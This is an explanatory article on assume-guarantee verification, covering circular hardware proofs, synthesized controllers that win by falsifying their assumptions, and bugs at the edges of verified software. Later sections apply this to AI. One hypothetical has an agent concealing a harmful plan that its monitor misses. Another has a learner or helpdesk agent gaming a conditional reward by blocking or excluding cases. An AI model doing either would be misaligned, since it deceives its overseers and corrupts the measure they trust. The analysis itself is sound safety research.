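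### A queue that hides its own bug

A proof can also go wrong because an assumption fails after the property does. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with an interface from a real design, to which they add a hypothetical bug. Component A sends packets to component B, which stores them in a queue with room for 8 and then passes them on. A signals "push" when it sends a packet, and B signals "pop" when it removes one from the queue. A small checking circuit keeps count by adding 1 for each push and subtracting 1 for each pop. The specification has one property for each component:

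- A never overfills the queue: the count plus any new push is at most 8.
- B never removes a packet from an empty queue: it signals "pop" only if the count is at least 1.

B's proof assumes A's property, and A's proof assumes B's.

Suppose B sometimes signals "pop" when the queue is empty and A is not sending anything. The count is 0, so B has broken its property, but A's property still holds because 0 + 0 is at most 8. The four-bit counter, which can hold 0 to 15, then subtracts 1 from 0 and wraps round to 15. At the next step, A's property requires that 15 plus any push be at most 8. This is impossible whether or not A sends a packet, so the failing run cannot continue without violating an assumption.

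Engineers call such a situation a dead end. Some verification tools discard every run that reaches one, even if a property failed earlier in the run. In this example, every run that exposes the bug reaches a dead end one step later, so these tools discard them all and report that B never removes a packet from an empty queue.

Tools that discard dead ends do so to avoid false alarms. Suppose an input must never keep the same value for three steps in a row. An engineer might express this with a small state machine that enters an error state after a violation, and an assumption that the machine never enters that state. The input sequence 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 breaks the rule at the fifth step, but the machine reaches the error state only at the sixth. If the tool reported a design failure at the fifth step, the engineer would consider it a false alarm. The SystemVerilog standard does not specify whether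 tools should discard dead ends. Some commercial tools keep them all by default, while others remove them, in some cases only those within a step or so of the end.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend writing assumptions that cannot produce dead ends. For the queue, A's property can become "if the count is 8, A does not push". In a correct design this is equivalent to the original property, because the count never exceeds 8. But when the faulty B drives the count to 15, the new property holds whatever A does, so the run can continue and the tool reports the bug.

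### A bus on which each side waits for the other

Agarwal and colleagues' other main case is a simplified version of a real system that could deadlock, meaning that its parts could wait for each other forever. The system used AXI4, a widely used ARM standard for connecting parts of a chip. A "master" asks to read or write data, and a "slave" carries out the request and responds. In this system, a read result may come in two halves, and the slave confirms each write with a separate message. AXI4 allows read and write responses to travel independently, but to save space the designers of both components put them in a single queue, which holds two items and handles them strictly in order.

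The deadlock arises as follows:

1. The slave sends the first half of a read result, which goes to the front of the master's queue. The master can't process it until the second half arrives.
2. The slave sends a write confirmation, which fills the master's queue.
3. The slave offers another write confirmation. The master has no room to accept it.
4. The second half of the read result is behind that confirmation in the slave's queue, so the slave can't send it.

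The engineers wanted to prove two properties. Property M is that whenever the slave offers a write confirmation, the master eventually accepts it. Property S is that once the master has accepted the first half of a read result, the slave eventually sends the second half. Both properties failed when the tool checked the master and slave together. But the real components were large and came from different designers, so the engineers needed separate proofs. Because each component depends on the other, it seems natural to prove M for the master while assuming S, and S for the slave while assuming M. Both of these proofs pass, even though both properties fail when the components are combined.

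Both proofs pass because their assumptions exclude the deadlock. If the slave never sends the second half, the master never accepts the waiting confirmation. Such a run violates M, so the tool discards it when proving S. The run also violates S, so the tool discards it when proving M. Agarwal and colleagues add that it's debatable which component has the bug, since changing either one would remove the deadlock.

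M and S are liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens but set no deadline. No finite run can break a liveness property, because the awaited event might still come. A safety property, in the technical sense, is one that a finite run can break, such as the limit on the queue. The argument about the first failure works directly only for safety properties, because there is no step at which a liveness property can be observed to fail.

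### McMillan's ordering rule

McMillan (1999), in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, gave a rule that makes circular proofs sound for both kinds of property. The engineer first puts the properties in an order that contains no circles. The proof that a property p holds at step t may then assume:

- properties that come before p in the order, at all steps up to and including t;
- any other property, and even p itself, but only at steps before t.

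The rule for two components uses the relation q ▷ p, read "q constrains p", which means that p holds at any step if q has held at every earlier step. In temporal logic this is ¬(q U ¬p), where U means "until". If the first component satisfies P₂ ▷ P₁ and the second satisfies P₁ ▷ P₂, then P₁ and P₂ both hold at every step when the components run together. Rushby checked this version by induction over the steps, using the theorem prover PVS.

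A liveness property holds at step t if whatever it requires from step t onwards eventually happens. In the deadlock, S is false at the step when the master accepts the first half, because the second half never comes. M is still true at that step and becomes false only later, when the slave offers a confirmation that the master never accepts. The unsound proof assumed M at all steps, including future ones, so it excluded this run because of the later violation. Under McMillan's rule, the proof of S at step t can assume M only up to step t, so it cannot exclude the run, and it fails.

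Agarwal and colleagues confirmed this with their tool. The check of S on the slave failed, both when it assumed M only at earlier steps and when it also assumed M at the current step. The corresponding checks of M on the master passed, but a user needs both properties to conclude that the system is free of deadlock. The rule also forbids the Skynet proof, because LA and LB each depend on the other at the same step and no order can satisfy both dependencies.

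The rule still permits useful circular proofs. McMillan applied it to a processor that executes instructions out of order. To prove that every instruction eventually produces a result, he had to assume that its inputs, which are the results of other instructions, eventually arrive. An instruction always enters the processor at least one step after the instructions whose results it needs, so the proof for an instruction that enters at step t needs to assume results only for those that entered by step t − 1. The tool finished in 3.2 seconds on a 1990s computer, and the proof covers any number of registers and execution units.

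Engineers don't always use the rule. Agarwal and colleagues found that maintaining an order among many properties is a burden, and that the conditions are easy to get wrong in SystemVerilog. They describe a common shortcut, which is to assume all the other components' properties at all steps in each component's proof. This is unsound for liveness properties but generally works for safety properties, except in cases such as the circle between f and g or the dead end in the queue. Rushby notes that some correct systems have no proof that follows McMillan's rule. Namjoshi and Trefler later strengthened the rule with auxiliary properties so that it can prove every true property of this type.

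### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

Engineers can also avoid the problem by giving each property a deadline, which turns it into a safety property. Agarwal and colleagues did this for the bus. They gave the master 8 steps to accept a write confirmation and varied how long the slave had to send the second half of a read result. Each proof still assumed the other component's property.

| Master's deadline (steps) | Slave's deadline (steps) | Proof for the master | Proof for the slave |
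|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 or fewer | passes | fails |
| 8 | 10 or 11 | fails | fails |
| 8 | 12 or more | fails | passes |

At least one proof fails in every row, and Agarwal and colleagues saw the same pattern for other values of the master's deadline. In a deadlock, both components eventually miss their deadlines, and the tool reports the failure of whichever misses first. If that is the slave, the master has not yet violated any assumption, so the tool does not discard the run.

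An engineer could still misread a single result. With both deadlines at 8 steps, the master's proof passes and the slave's fails, and the fault seems to lie with the master because it doesn't accept a confirmation in the failing run. If the engineer responds by raising the slave's deadline to 12, the slave's proof passes but the master's fails, so adjusting the deadlines can't make the deadlock disappear.

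Choosing a deadline takes trial and error, because one that is too short makes correct behaviour look like a fault. But a property without a deadline may guarantee very little. YosysHQ advises users to replace liveness properties in almost all cases and gives the example of a deadlocked design that restarts when a 64-bit counter overflows. The design satisfies "eventually", but at a billion counts per second the counter would take about 585 years to overflow. The notation is also a hazard. A SystemVerilog expression that engineers had used for "eventually" became true of every design when the language standard changed in 2009, which surprised even Agarwal and colleagues.

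### AI components certified against each other

Several recent proposals apply assume-guarantee reasoning to AI agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is guaranteed to issue refunds only within an authorized limit, assuming that a separate policy service supplies valid information about authorizations. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) derives assumptions about an agent's deployment from guarantees that come with the software modules behind its tools. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes to check an agent's plan against its instructions and policies, then check whether the agent may act in its surroundings, and finally monitor its actions as it carries out the plan. Each layer assumes what the previous layer guarantees. The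 paper lists the extension to several agents as an open problem.

The hardware cases do not involve AI, but they suggest that separate certificates for AI components could all be correct while the combined system is unsafe. Suppose testers establish that an AI agent reports its plans accurately whenever a working monitor is watching it, and that the monitor catches harmful plans whenever the agent's reports are accurate. If the agent conceals a harmful plan and the monitor misses it, neither certificate has been violated, because, as with Skynet, each one applies only when the other component works.

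Circular assumptions are a problem even when the probabilities are high. Suppose the agent reports accurately in 99 per cent of the runs in which the monitor works, and the monitor works in 99 per cent of the runs in which the agent reports accurately. Out of 1,000 runs, both could work in just 99, only the agent in 1, only the monitor in 1, and neither in 899. If the monitor instead works in 99 per cent of all runs, whatever the agent reports, then both work in at least 98 per cent. Bensalem and colleagues multiply probabilities along their chain of layers in this way, which requires a first layer whose reliability does not depend on the later ones.

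One remedy is therefore to certify the safeguard first, against anything the AI might do, and then let the AI's certificate rely on it. Brorholt and colleagues use such an order for their cars, working from back to front. A car cannot stop the car behind from hitting it, so its own shield cannot keep it safe alone. Each car's shield assumes only that the cars behind it keep their guarantees, so the rearmost car's shield assumes nothing about the others. In tests with ten cars, they saw no safety violations.

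The alternative is to certify all the components together, as Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) do in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for agents whose obligations depend on each other. In one of their test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal, and the runner must always have a way back until it gets there. A shield that allowed for the others leaving their plates at any moment would keep the runner out of the doorways. Adalat and colleagues instead oblige the other two to stay on their plates, and their algorithm checks all the agents' obligations together. It starts with all states of the combined system and repeatedly removes those from which the agents' permitted actions could lead to a violation or to a state already removed. If the starting state remains,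 the agents can act separately and still be safe, by the same step-by-step induction as in McMillan's rule.

This joint check requires a finite model of the combined system, which nobody has for AI agents that work on the open internet. The resulting guarantee holds only if every agent's shield stays in place and the obligations change only between episodes. Certifying the safeguard first may be easier, but the safeguard would then have to work even when the AI's reports are false.

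## Controllers that succeed by making an assumption false

In reactive synthesis, software builds a controller directly from its specification, whereas people designed the systems discussed so far and then proved something about them. The controller is sure to meet its specification, but if the specification has the form A → G, the controller may meet it by making the assumption A false.

### Synthesis as a game

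A synthesis tool solves the same kind of game as the algorithm that proposed an assumption about the "cancel" signal. In each round the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs, and play goes on forever. The system wins if the trace satisfies A → G. A winning strategy is a rule for choosing outputs that wins whatever the environment does. If one exists, the specification is realizable, and the tool turns the strategy into a controller.

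Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, remark that synthesis replaces the problem of designing the right system with that of designing the right specification. An engineer who verifies an existing design can check it against the specification, and a failing trace reveals a mistake in one of them. Synthesis starts without a design to check the specification against, so an error in the specification carries over into the controller.

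### A robot that keeps a door shut

Suppose the delivery robot has to carry parcels between a corridor and a storeroom whose door opens outwards. The robot can be in the storeroom, at a waiting spot in the corridor, or in the area that the door swings through. The rules are:

- The robot starts at the waiting spot, with the door closed.
- In each round the robot moves or stays put, and then people in the building open the door, close it or leave it alone.
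- While the door is open, the robot can drive between the waiting spot and the storeroom in one move.
- While the door is closed, the robot can drive between the waiting spot and the swing area.
- The door cannot open while the robot is in the swing area.

The guarantee G is that the robot visits both the storeroom and the waiting spot infinitely often. As with the "cancel" signal, no controller can ensure this on its own, because the door might stay closed forever. The designer therefore adds the assumption A that the door is open infinitely often, written G F open.

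One winning strategy is to cross whenever the door is open and to wait otherwise. Another is to drive into the swing area in the first round and stay there. The door then never opens, so A is false and A → G is true, although the robot never delivers a parcel. The blocking controller is simpler, since it doesn't need to check whether the door is open. Bloem and colleagues note that a tool that also optimizes for something like circuit size may use the freedom that a broken assumption gives it.

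Real tools produce such controllers. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) gave the synthesis tool slugs a maze with two rows and three columns, whose walls let a robot change rows only in the middle column. The tool controls one robot, which has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The specification assumes that a second robot keeps visiting the other two corners. The robots move one cell at a time and cannot share a cell, but both can reach their corners if they take turns in the middle.

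The controller from slugs instead drives the first robot to the lower left corner once the second has moved to the upper row, and keeps it there. The second robot can never visit that corner again, so the assumption fails and the first robot has no further obligations. If the second robot doesn't set off immediately, the first parks permanently in the middle passage.

### The GR(1) fragment

Like many synthesis tools, slugs accepts specifications in a restricted form called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). Synthesis time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula for unrestricted temporal logic, but the growth is only singly exponential for GR(1). At length 10, for example, 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, while 2 to the power 2¹⁰ has 309 digits.

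In return, the designer has to build both the assumptions and the guarantees from three kinds of condition:

| Kind of condition | Form | Assumption in the door game | Guarantee in the door game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | no temporal operators | the door is closed | the robot is at the waiting spot |
| Safety | G ψ, where ψ relates a step to the next one | the door does not open while the robot is in the swing area | the robot enters and leaves the storeroom only through an open door |
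| Recurring | G F ψ | the door is open | the robot is in the storeroom; the robot is at the waiting spot |

### Testing for well-separation

A specification is well-separated if the system cannot force its environment to break the assumptions. As early as 2008, Chatterjee and colleagues similarly required that the environment have some way to satisfy any assumption placed on it. Their simplest example of an assumption that fails this requirement is that one of the system's own outputs eventually comes on, which the system can falsify by keeping it off.

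Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, developed a test for this defect. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, added it to slugs and describe it as follows:

1. Keep all the assumptions.
2. Replace the initial and safety guarantees with "true", so that the system may make any move.
3. Replace the system's recurring goal with "false", so that no trace can satisfy it.
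4. Use the ordinary synthesis algorithm to compute whether the system can win this new game from any state that the environment can reach.

Since the goal is now impossible, the system can win only by making an assumption fail. In the door game, the robot wins by driving into the swing area, so the specification is not well-separated. If the door slid into the wall instead, the robot could not stop it from opening, and the specification would be well-separated.

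The designer can also repair the assumption by changing it to G F (open ∨ robot in the swing area), which requires the door to keep opening only if the robot stays out of its way. A robot that parks in the swing area now makes the assumption true, so it must still deliver parcels, and it loses the game because it delivers none while parked. The strategy of crossing whenever the door is open still wins.

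*Spectra* (2019) describes a specification language and tools that help engineers find the assumptions at fault. The tools provide a strategy by which the system can force the violation, and a minimal set of assumptions that together make the violation possible.

Maoz and Ringert tested 79 specifications and concluded that the defect is "a common problem". Eight years later, *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) called it a known quality issue. *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2020) found that vacuity is also common in such specifications. The tables in Conner and colleagues' paper report results for 45 specifications that their software generated, of which 21 were not well-separated. This share doesn't estimate how often ordinary projects have the defect, because many of the 45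 are variants of the same task and the team varied the assumptions on purpose.

A failed test doesn't always indicate a dangerous controller. In one of Conner and colleagues' simulated tasks, the specification assumes that the robot never carries two items at once. A separate guarantee forbids the controller from picking up an item while the robot is carrying another. The test removes that guarantee, so the robot can pick up a second item and break the assumption, which the real controller would never do. Conner and colleagues rewrote the assumptions to restrict the next state instead of the current one. Five of the seven specifications they tried then passed, and in all seven cases slugs produced the same controller as before.

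The test can also be slow. For one hand-written specification, slugs needed about 65 minutes to decide that a controller exists, but the well-separation test had not finished after 12 hours.

### Ways to prevent forced violations

GR(1) tools already include a partial remedy, called strict semantics. Under these semantics, the system loses if it breaks a safety guarantee before the environment has broken a safety assumption, even if the environment is bound to break one later.

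Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with a system that must grant every request at the next step. The assumptions are that requests arrive infinitely often and that no request arrives while an earlier one is waiting for a grant. Under the plain reading of A → G, the system can win by never granting a request. After the first request, the environment must either stop sending requests or send another before the first is granted, and either choice breaks an assumption. Under strict semantics the system loses, because it breaks its guarantee one step after the first request, before the environment has broken any assumption.

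Strict semantics no longer helps if the guarantee is only that a grant comes eventually, which is a liveness property. The system never breaks this guarantee at a definite step, so it can again refuse every request. Strict semantics doesn't help in the door game either, because a robot that parks in the swing area has broken no safety guarantee.

Bloem and colleagues also review two stronger requirements from earlier work. An assumption-preserving system never prevents the environment from fulfilling the assumptions. A best-effort system may do so only when the guarantees can't be achieved otherwise. For example, if the robot's job were to guard the swing area permanently, it would have to keep the door shut, which only the best-effort requirement, of the two, would allow.

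A designer can ensure that every possible controller is assumption-preserving by first checking that the environment can satisfy its assumptions whatever the system does. This amounts to synthesis with the two players' roles exchanged. *Discrete Event Controller Synthesis*, part of the documentation for another synthesis tool, MTSA, describes a command for this check and credits the idea to a 2010 paper by D'Ippolito and colleagues. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong. The original door specification would fail it, even though the strategy of crossing when the door is open harms nobody.

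Majumdar and colleagues instead keep the specification and restrict the choice of controller. They require a controller to be non-conflicting, which means that after any finite run, the environment can still satisfy its recurring assumptions. In the maze, their algorithm finds the strategy in which the robots take turns.

No change to the formula A → G can express this requirement, because it depends on the runs a controller makes possible as well as the run that occurs. Suppose a controller cycles through three states forever. The controller is acceptable if the environment could have left the cycle on every lap and satisfied its assumptions, but not if the controller gives it no way to leave. The trace is the same in both cases.

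The new algorithm needs four nested loops of computation where standard GR(1) synthesis needs three, but the worst-case time still grows with the square of the number of states. The larger drawback is that some realizable specifications, such as the one for the robot that guards the swing area, have no non-conflicting controller. The method also ensures only that the assumptions can be satisfied, not that they will be, since a non-conflicting robot leaves the door free to open but people still have to open it.

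Similarly, Gorenstein and colleagues' "kind controllers" do not prevent the environment from satisfying any of its assumptions, even where the specification would let them. Gorenstein and colleagues also offer heuristics that detect the defect faster than the full test. All these methods apply before a controller is used, whereas *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu et al., 2026) presents a way to adapt a specification after a run has violated an assumption.

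### Robot supervisors that abandon their task

A September 2026 study by Conner and colleagues shows how a sensible attempt to repair an assumption can introduce the defect. They synthesized supervisors, which are controllers that decide what a robot does next. A supervisor activates a capability, such as moving or grasping, and the robot's software reports whether it completed or failed. The study covers four domains: a coffee machine, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated household delivery robot and a quadcopter. The coffee machine and the delivery robot each have a simpler and a more complex version, for six comparisons in total.

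If every attempt to move can fail, no supervisor can guarantee a delivery. The designer therefore wants to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed. Conner and colleagues first wrote this as

G F (move activated → X move completed).

This assumption was too weak. After each failed move, the supervisor has to log the failure, and moving is not active during that step. This makes the "if" part false and the formula inside G F true. An environment in which every move fails can therefore satisfy the assumption, and slugs reported that no supervisor existed for the river puzzle or for either version of the delivery task.

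The natural repair is a "pending" flag, which comes on when the supervisor first tries to move and stays on until a move succeeds. The assumption becomes

G F (move pending → X move completed).

The logging step no longer satisfies the assumption, and slugs found supervisors for these tasks. But only the supervisor controls whether to try again. If it stops after a failure, the flag stays on forever, and no move can be completed because none is under way. The assumption is then false, and the supervisor no longer has to reach its goal.

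In the simpler delivery task, the robot has to bring butter and bread from the kitchen to the dining table. One synthesized supervisor can enter a three-state cycle in which it keeps activating the put-down capability and never moves the robot again. That supervisor contained 12 traps, or cycles with no route to the goal. Conner and colleagues repeated the synthesis 44 times, with two ways of encoding the actions and 22 orders of declaring the variables, and every resulting supervisor contained a trap. They also found traps in the delivery task with doors and in the quadcopter's supervisor.

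They also tried adding a guarantee that the supervisor keeps retrying whatever is pending, but slugs returned the same supervisors as before, including the traps. The new guarantee was another recurring condition on the right-hand side of A → G, so a supervisor that broke the assumption didn't have to satisfy it or any of the others.

The problem was not clear from the size of the specification or from the time and memory that synthesis needed. In the simpler delivery task, peak memory use was within 6 per cent of that for the sound version, and synthesis took 1.4 to 2 times as long. The team first noticed the problem when they inspected a strategy by hand, and then wrote a program to audit every strategy that slugs produces. This program follows each transition from the starting state and checks for dead ends, breaches of the protocol between supervisor and capabilities, and cycles from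 which the supervisor cannot reach the goal. Its running time is proportional to the size of the strategy, and the largest strategy had 677 states. If it finds a defect, the software does not build the controller.

Every trap occurred in a specification that was not well-separated. By the count above, 21 specifications had that defect. Of these, 16 were realizable, and 11 of those 16 gave supervisors that passed the audit. The well-separation test therefore flagged every specification that produced a trap, but also many that did no harm in these runs. Conner and colleagues leave open whether a well-separated specification could ever produce a trap.

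Passing the audit shows only that a route to the goal always exists. The supervisor might still circle forever without taking it. The quadcopter's goal included a programmed abort, so the audit did not test whether the mission would succeed.

Conner and colleagues recommend dropping the assumption of eventual success, which the supervisor could violate, and changing the supervisor's recurring goal to "reach the task's goal or observe a failure". Every controller they built this way passed the audit, but the guarantee is weaker. The supervisor must reach the task's goal if only finitely many failures occur, whereas it may never do so if failures keep recurring, even with successes in between. Conner's team tested this version in more than a dozen quadcopter flights. When the tracking system briefly lost the aircraft, the supervisor logged the failure and landed the aircraft as intended.

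### Optimizers rewarded for a conditional

None of these studies involves a learning system, but the door game suggests when training could have the same result. Suppose a robot learns by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for every run that satisfies A → G and 0 for every other run. People always open the door unless the robot blocks it, and the robot completes its deliveries in 90 per cent of the runs in which it tries. Trying then earns 0.9 on average, while blocking the door earns 1. The two strategies are equally good for a synthesis tool, which searches only for strategies that never fail, but blocking is better for a learner that sometimes fails.

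Bloem and colleagues describe another scoring method that gives 2 whenever the system satisfies the guarantee, 1 when the guarantee and the assumption both fail, and 0 when only the guarantee fails. Under this method, trying scores 1.8 on average and blocking scores 1. But if the robot succeeded in only 40 per cent of attempts, trying would score 0.8, and blocking would again score higher. A tool that maximizes the worst-case score would rank the two strategies equally even with a perfect robot, because people might never open the door, and then both strategies score 1.

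The analogy is weakest here because developers seldom write a reward as a logical conditional. If the robot is rewarded only for delivered parcels, it earns nothing by blocking the door. But a reward can be conditional even if nobody wrote it that way. Suppose developers score an AI helpdesk agent on the share of problems it solves, excluding cases in which the customer never answered a follow-up question. The agent could raise its score by asking difficult customers questions they are unlikely to answer.

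A synthesis algorithm also searches differently from a learning system. It examines every move in a small game with complete rules, so if blocking wins, the algorithm will count it among the winning strategies. A learning system has to discover blocking during training or work it out by reasoning, and it may do neither.

The hazard carries over to AI systems more easily than the methods for detecting it. The well-separation test requires a full list of the ways the system can affect its surroundings, which nobody has for an AI agent that deals with people. The audit requires a program to list the controller's states and follow them one by one, which it cannot do for a large neural network.

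## Assumptions that fail where the system runs

The delivery robot's proof no longer applies on a wet floor, although its assumptions are consistent and the verifier had plenty of cases to check. Verified software also depends on its environment. It runs on an operating system, stores data on a disk and sends messages over a network, and its proof assumes, without verifying, how these behave.

A proof's trusted base is everything it relies on without proving. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists one project's trusted base, including the compiler, the platform the code runs on, and the programs that call the code, which have to respect its stated conditions on inputs. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues survey more than 30 systems in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023) and warn that a program with a correct proof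 can fail if its compiler does not follow the rules of the language.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. All three keep copies of data on several servers:

- IronFleet implements Paxos, a protocol by which servers agree on the order of operations even if some of them crash.
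- Verdi does the same with a protocol called Raft, and also saves its data to disk so that a crashed server can recover.
- Chapar stores named values and guarantees causal consistency, which means that anyone who sees the effect of an event can also see its cause.

The team read the code, specifications and documentation to identify each system's assumptions, then wrote tests for those that looked doubtful. They also used a fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs and conditions, to disturb the network and file system while the systems ran. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it, and they checked for bugs already known from unverified systems.

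The team found 16 bugs. Eleven involved the shim layer, the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system. The last column shows how many PK, the team's own test kit, detects.

| Location | Bugs | Detected by PK |
|---|---|---|
| Interface layer: communication | 5 | 5 |
| Interface layer: disk operations | 3 | 3 |
| Interface layer: limits on memory and message size | 3 | 2 |
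| Verification tools | 3 | 2 |
| Specifications | 2 | 1 |

In more than eight months, the team found no bug in the verified protocols, although they looked for such bugs specifically.

### A request that arrives in pieces

One of Verdi's bugs came from a false assumption about how an operating system delivers data. Clients send their requests over TCP, which delivers bytes in the right order but does not mark where one message ends and the next begins. The failure happens as follows:

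1. A client sends a request, say 1,000 bytes long.
2. The server calls the operating system's "receive" function, which returns the bytes that have arrived so far, perhaps only the first 600.
3. The server's interface code treats these 600 bytes as the whole request and tries to decode them.
4. Decoding fails, and the server crashes.

The fix is to buffer incoming bytes until the request is complete. The proof could not reveal the bug because Verdi's verified code starts from requests that the interface layer has already decoded. The assumption that requests arrive whole is also easy to miss in casual testing, since short ones usually do.

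### A packet that arrives twice

Chapar's servers send each other updates over UDP, a simpler protocol that may lose, duplicate or reorder packets. Each update carries a record of the earlier updates it depends on, and a server applies it only after applying those. Fonseca and colleagues constructed this failure with three clients, each connected to a different server:

1. Client A sets "key" to "NA".
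2. Client A then sets "key" to "Request".
3. Client B reads "Request" and responds by setting "key-effect" to "Reply".
4. All these updates reach client C's server. The network then delivers a second copy of the packet from step 1.
5. The server checks whether it has applied everything that this old update depends on. It has, so it applies the update again and changes "key" back to "NA".
6. Client C reads "Reply" under "key-effect" but "NA" under "key". C sees the reply but not the request that caused it, which is exactly what causal consistency forbids.

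The algorithm is correct on a network that never duplicates packets, and Chapar's developers replied that consistency holds if the communication properties stated in their model hold. But the code that connected the program to the network used a protocol that doesn't satisfy the stated assumption. Lost packets are a problem for the same reason. Chapar never resends a lost packet, so clients of the server that should have received it never see that update, and the server may also hold back later updates that depend on it.

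### Disks, memory and errors

Verdi's recovery code contained three false assumptions about files. The server logs recent events and saves a snapshot of its whole state after every 1,000 events. One assumption was that log entries are always complete, but a crash can interrupt a write, and a server with a partial entry in its log crashed again each time it tried to recover. The code also erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

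The third bug is harder to notice because it doesn't cause a crash. The server treated any failure to open its snapshot as a sign that no snapshot existed, but opening a file can also fail because too many others are open. In a test by Fonseca and colleagues, a server recovering from a crash then gave answers as if none of the earlier operations had happened.

Another Verdi bug was in code generated from the verified program. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server built a list of the missing entries with a function that calls itself once per entry. This exhausted the memory reserved for such calls and crashed the leader. The lagging server could then crash each new leader in the same way and bring down the whole system. The proof about the function's result was correct, but it did not cover how much memory the function needs.

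IronFleet had no bugs of this kind in its interface layer. It had the fewest unverified components of the three, and its developers had proved that every message fits into a UDP packet, which required limiting how much state the system can hold.

### False reports from the tools

The bugs in the verification tools could make a false theorem appear proved. IronFleet's distribution combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed as soon as it started. The program that managed the build stopped reading at the first message it recognized and missed the later crash message. It therefore reported success and produced an executable for any program, even one that asserted "false".

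The two faults in specifications let incorrect programs pass verification. IronFleet's servers executed each request only once, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the software still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to guarantee this behavior. In Chapar, a test program was supposed to check that a photo had arrived, but it instead checked for the accompanying post, which it had already found, so the check could never fail.

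### The PK test kit

Fonseca and colleagues built PK to test the places where they had found bugs. It has four parts:

- Three small programs use Verdi's interface layer without the verified code. They check what the verified code takes for granted, namely that messages between servers, messages from clients and the recovered log are intact.
- A fuzzer sits between a program and the operating system. It duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts writes and returns errors that a real operating system might return.
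- Another tool disables pieces of the implementation and runs the verifier again. If the proof still passes, the specification may be incomplete.
- A set of deliberately faulty inputs checks that the verification tools report failure when they should.

PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the leader's memory exhaustion, the wrong check on the photo, and a fault that made a verifier report success after a user interrupted it. This score is weak evidence of how PK would perform on a new system, because the team designed the kit after finding the bugs.

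### What the proofs did prevent

Fonseca and colleagues also sampled about 550 bug reports, covering one year, from four widely used distributed systems without proofs. Twelve of the reports concerned protocol bugs, with at least one in every system. The verified systems had no protocol bugs, which suggests that the proofs eliminated the kind of bug they addressed. The bugs that remained in the verified systems were at the boundary between what the developers had proved and what they had assumed. The team's explanation is that a bug in verified code survives only if a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier conceals it, whereas a single mistake in the interface layer is enough to cause a bug.

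This is not a controlled comparison, and the team warn against comparing the bug counts directly. The unverified systems are larger, offer more features and have far more users to report faults. Three prototypes and 16 bugs are also a small sample, and nobody knows how many bugs the search missed. The team concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have undercounted bugs elsewhere in the trusted base.

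Later cases show a similar pattern. MIT CSAIL's lecture notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, mention comparable interface bugs in FSCQ, a verified file system. In 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described a weekend of tests on lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and verified in the programming language Lean. An AI agent ran 105 million fuzzing tests and found no memory errors in the program's own code. But it found that the program crashes on a small archive labelled as containing an enormous file, because nobody had verified the part that reads archives. The same kind of file exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the support code beneath every Lean program. When a program requests close to 2⁶⁴ bytes, the runtime adds 24 for its own use, the sum wraps round to about 23, and the program receives only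 that many bytes of memory.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who helped develop two verified cryptographic libraries, writes in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that the HACL* library has been in use for nine years, including in Firefox and Linux. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the small pieces of unverified code that adapt the library to different machines.

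He also wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of the newer library, libcrux. But *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), last revised that June, reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine are in unverified code. The other four are in verified specifications and proofs, and include a wrong constant and a false proof about how the software stores data. The boundary of the verified code is therefore a good place to look for bugs first, but an engineer can't assume that everything inside it is sound.

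### Certificates for neural networks

Researchers also prove properties of neural networks, most often robustness. A robustness certificate for an image is a proof that the network gives the same label to every image within a distance ε of it, so slight changes to the pixels can't change the label. Most of these proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers with unlimited digits. But in practice networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation.

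Rounding can break properties that hold in exact arithmetic. For example, SoftSign, a function used in some neural networks, never decreases as its input grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to attack verified networks. They changed the brightness of an image until a verifier could only just certify it, found a nearby image on which the network almost changed its answer, and made tiny random changes to that image until rounding errors changed the answer. They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five implementations of the same network operations, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The attack worked in 32 of 64 cases on an implementation that used a fast method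 with larger rounding errors, but in 8 of 64 on one that used matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor.

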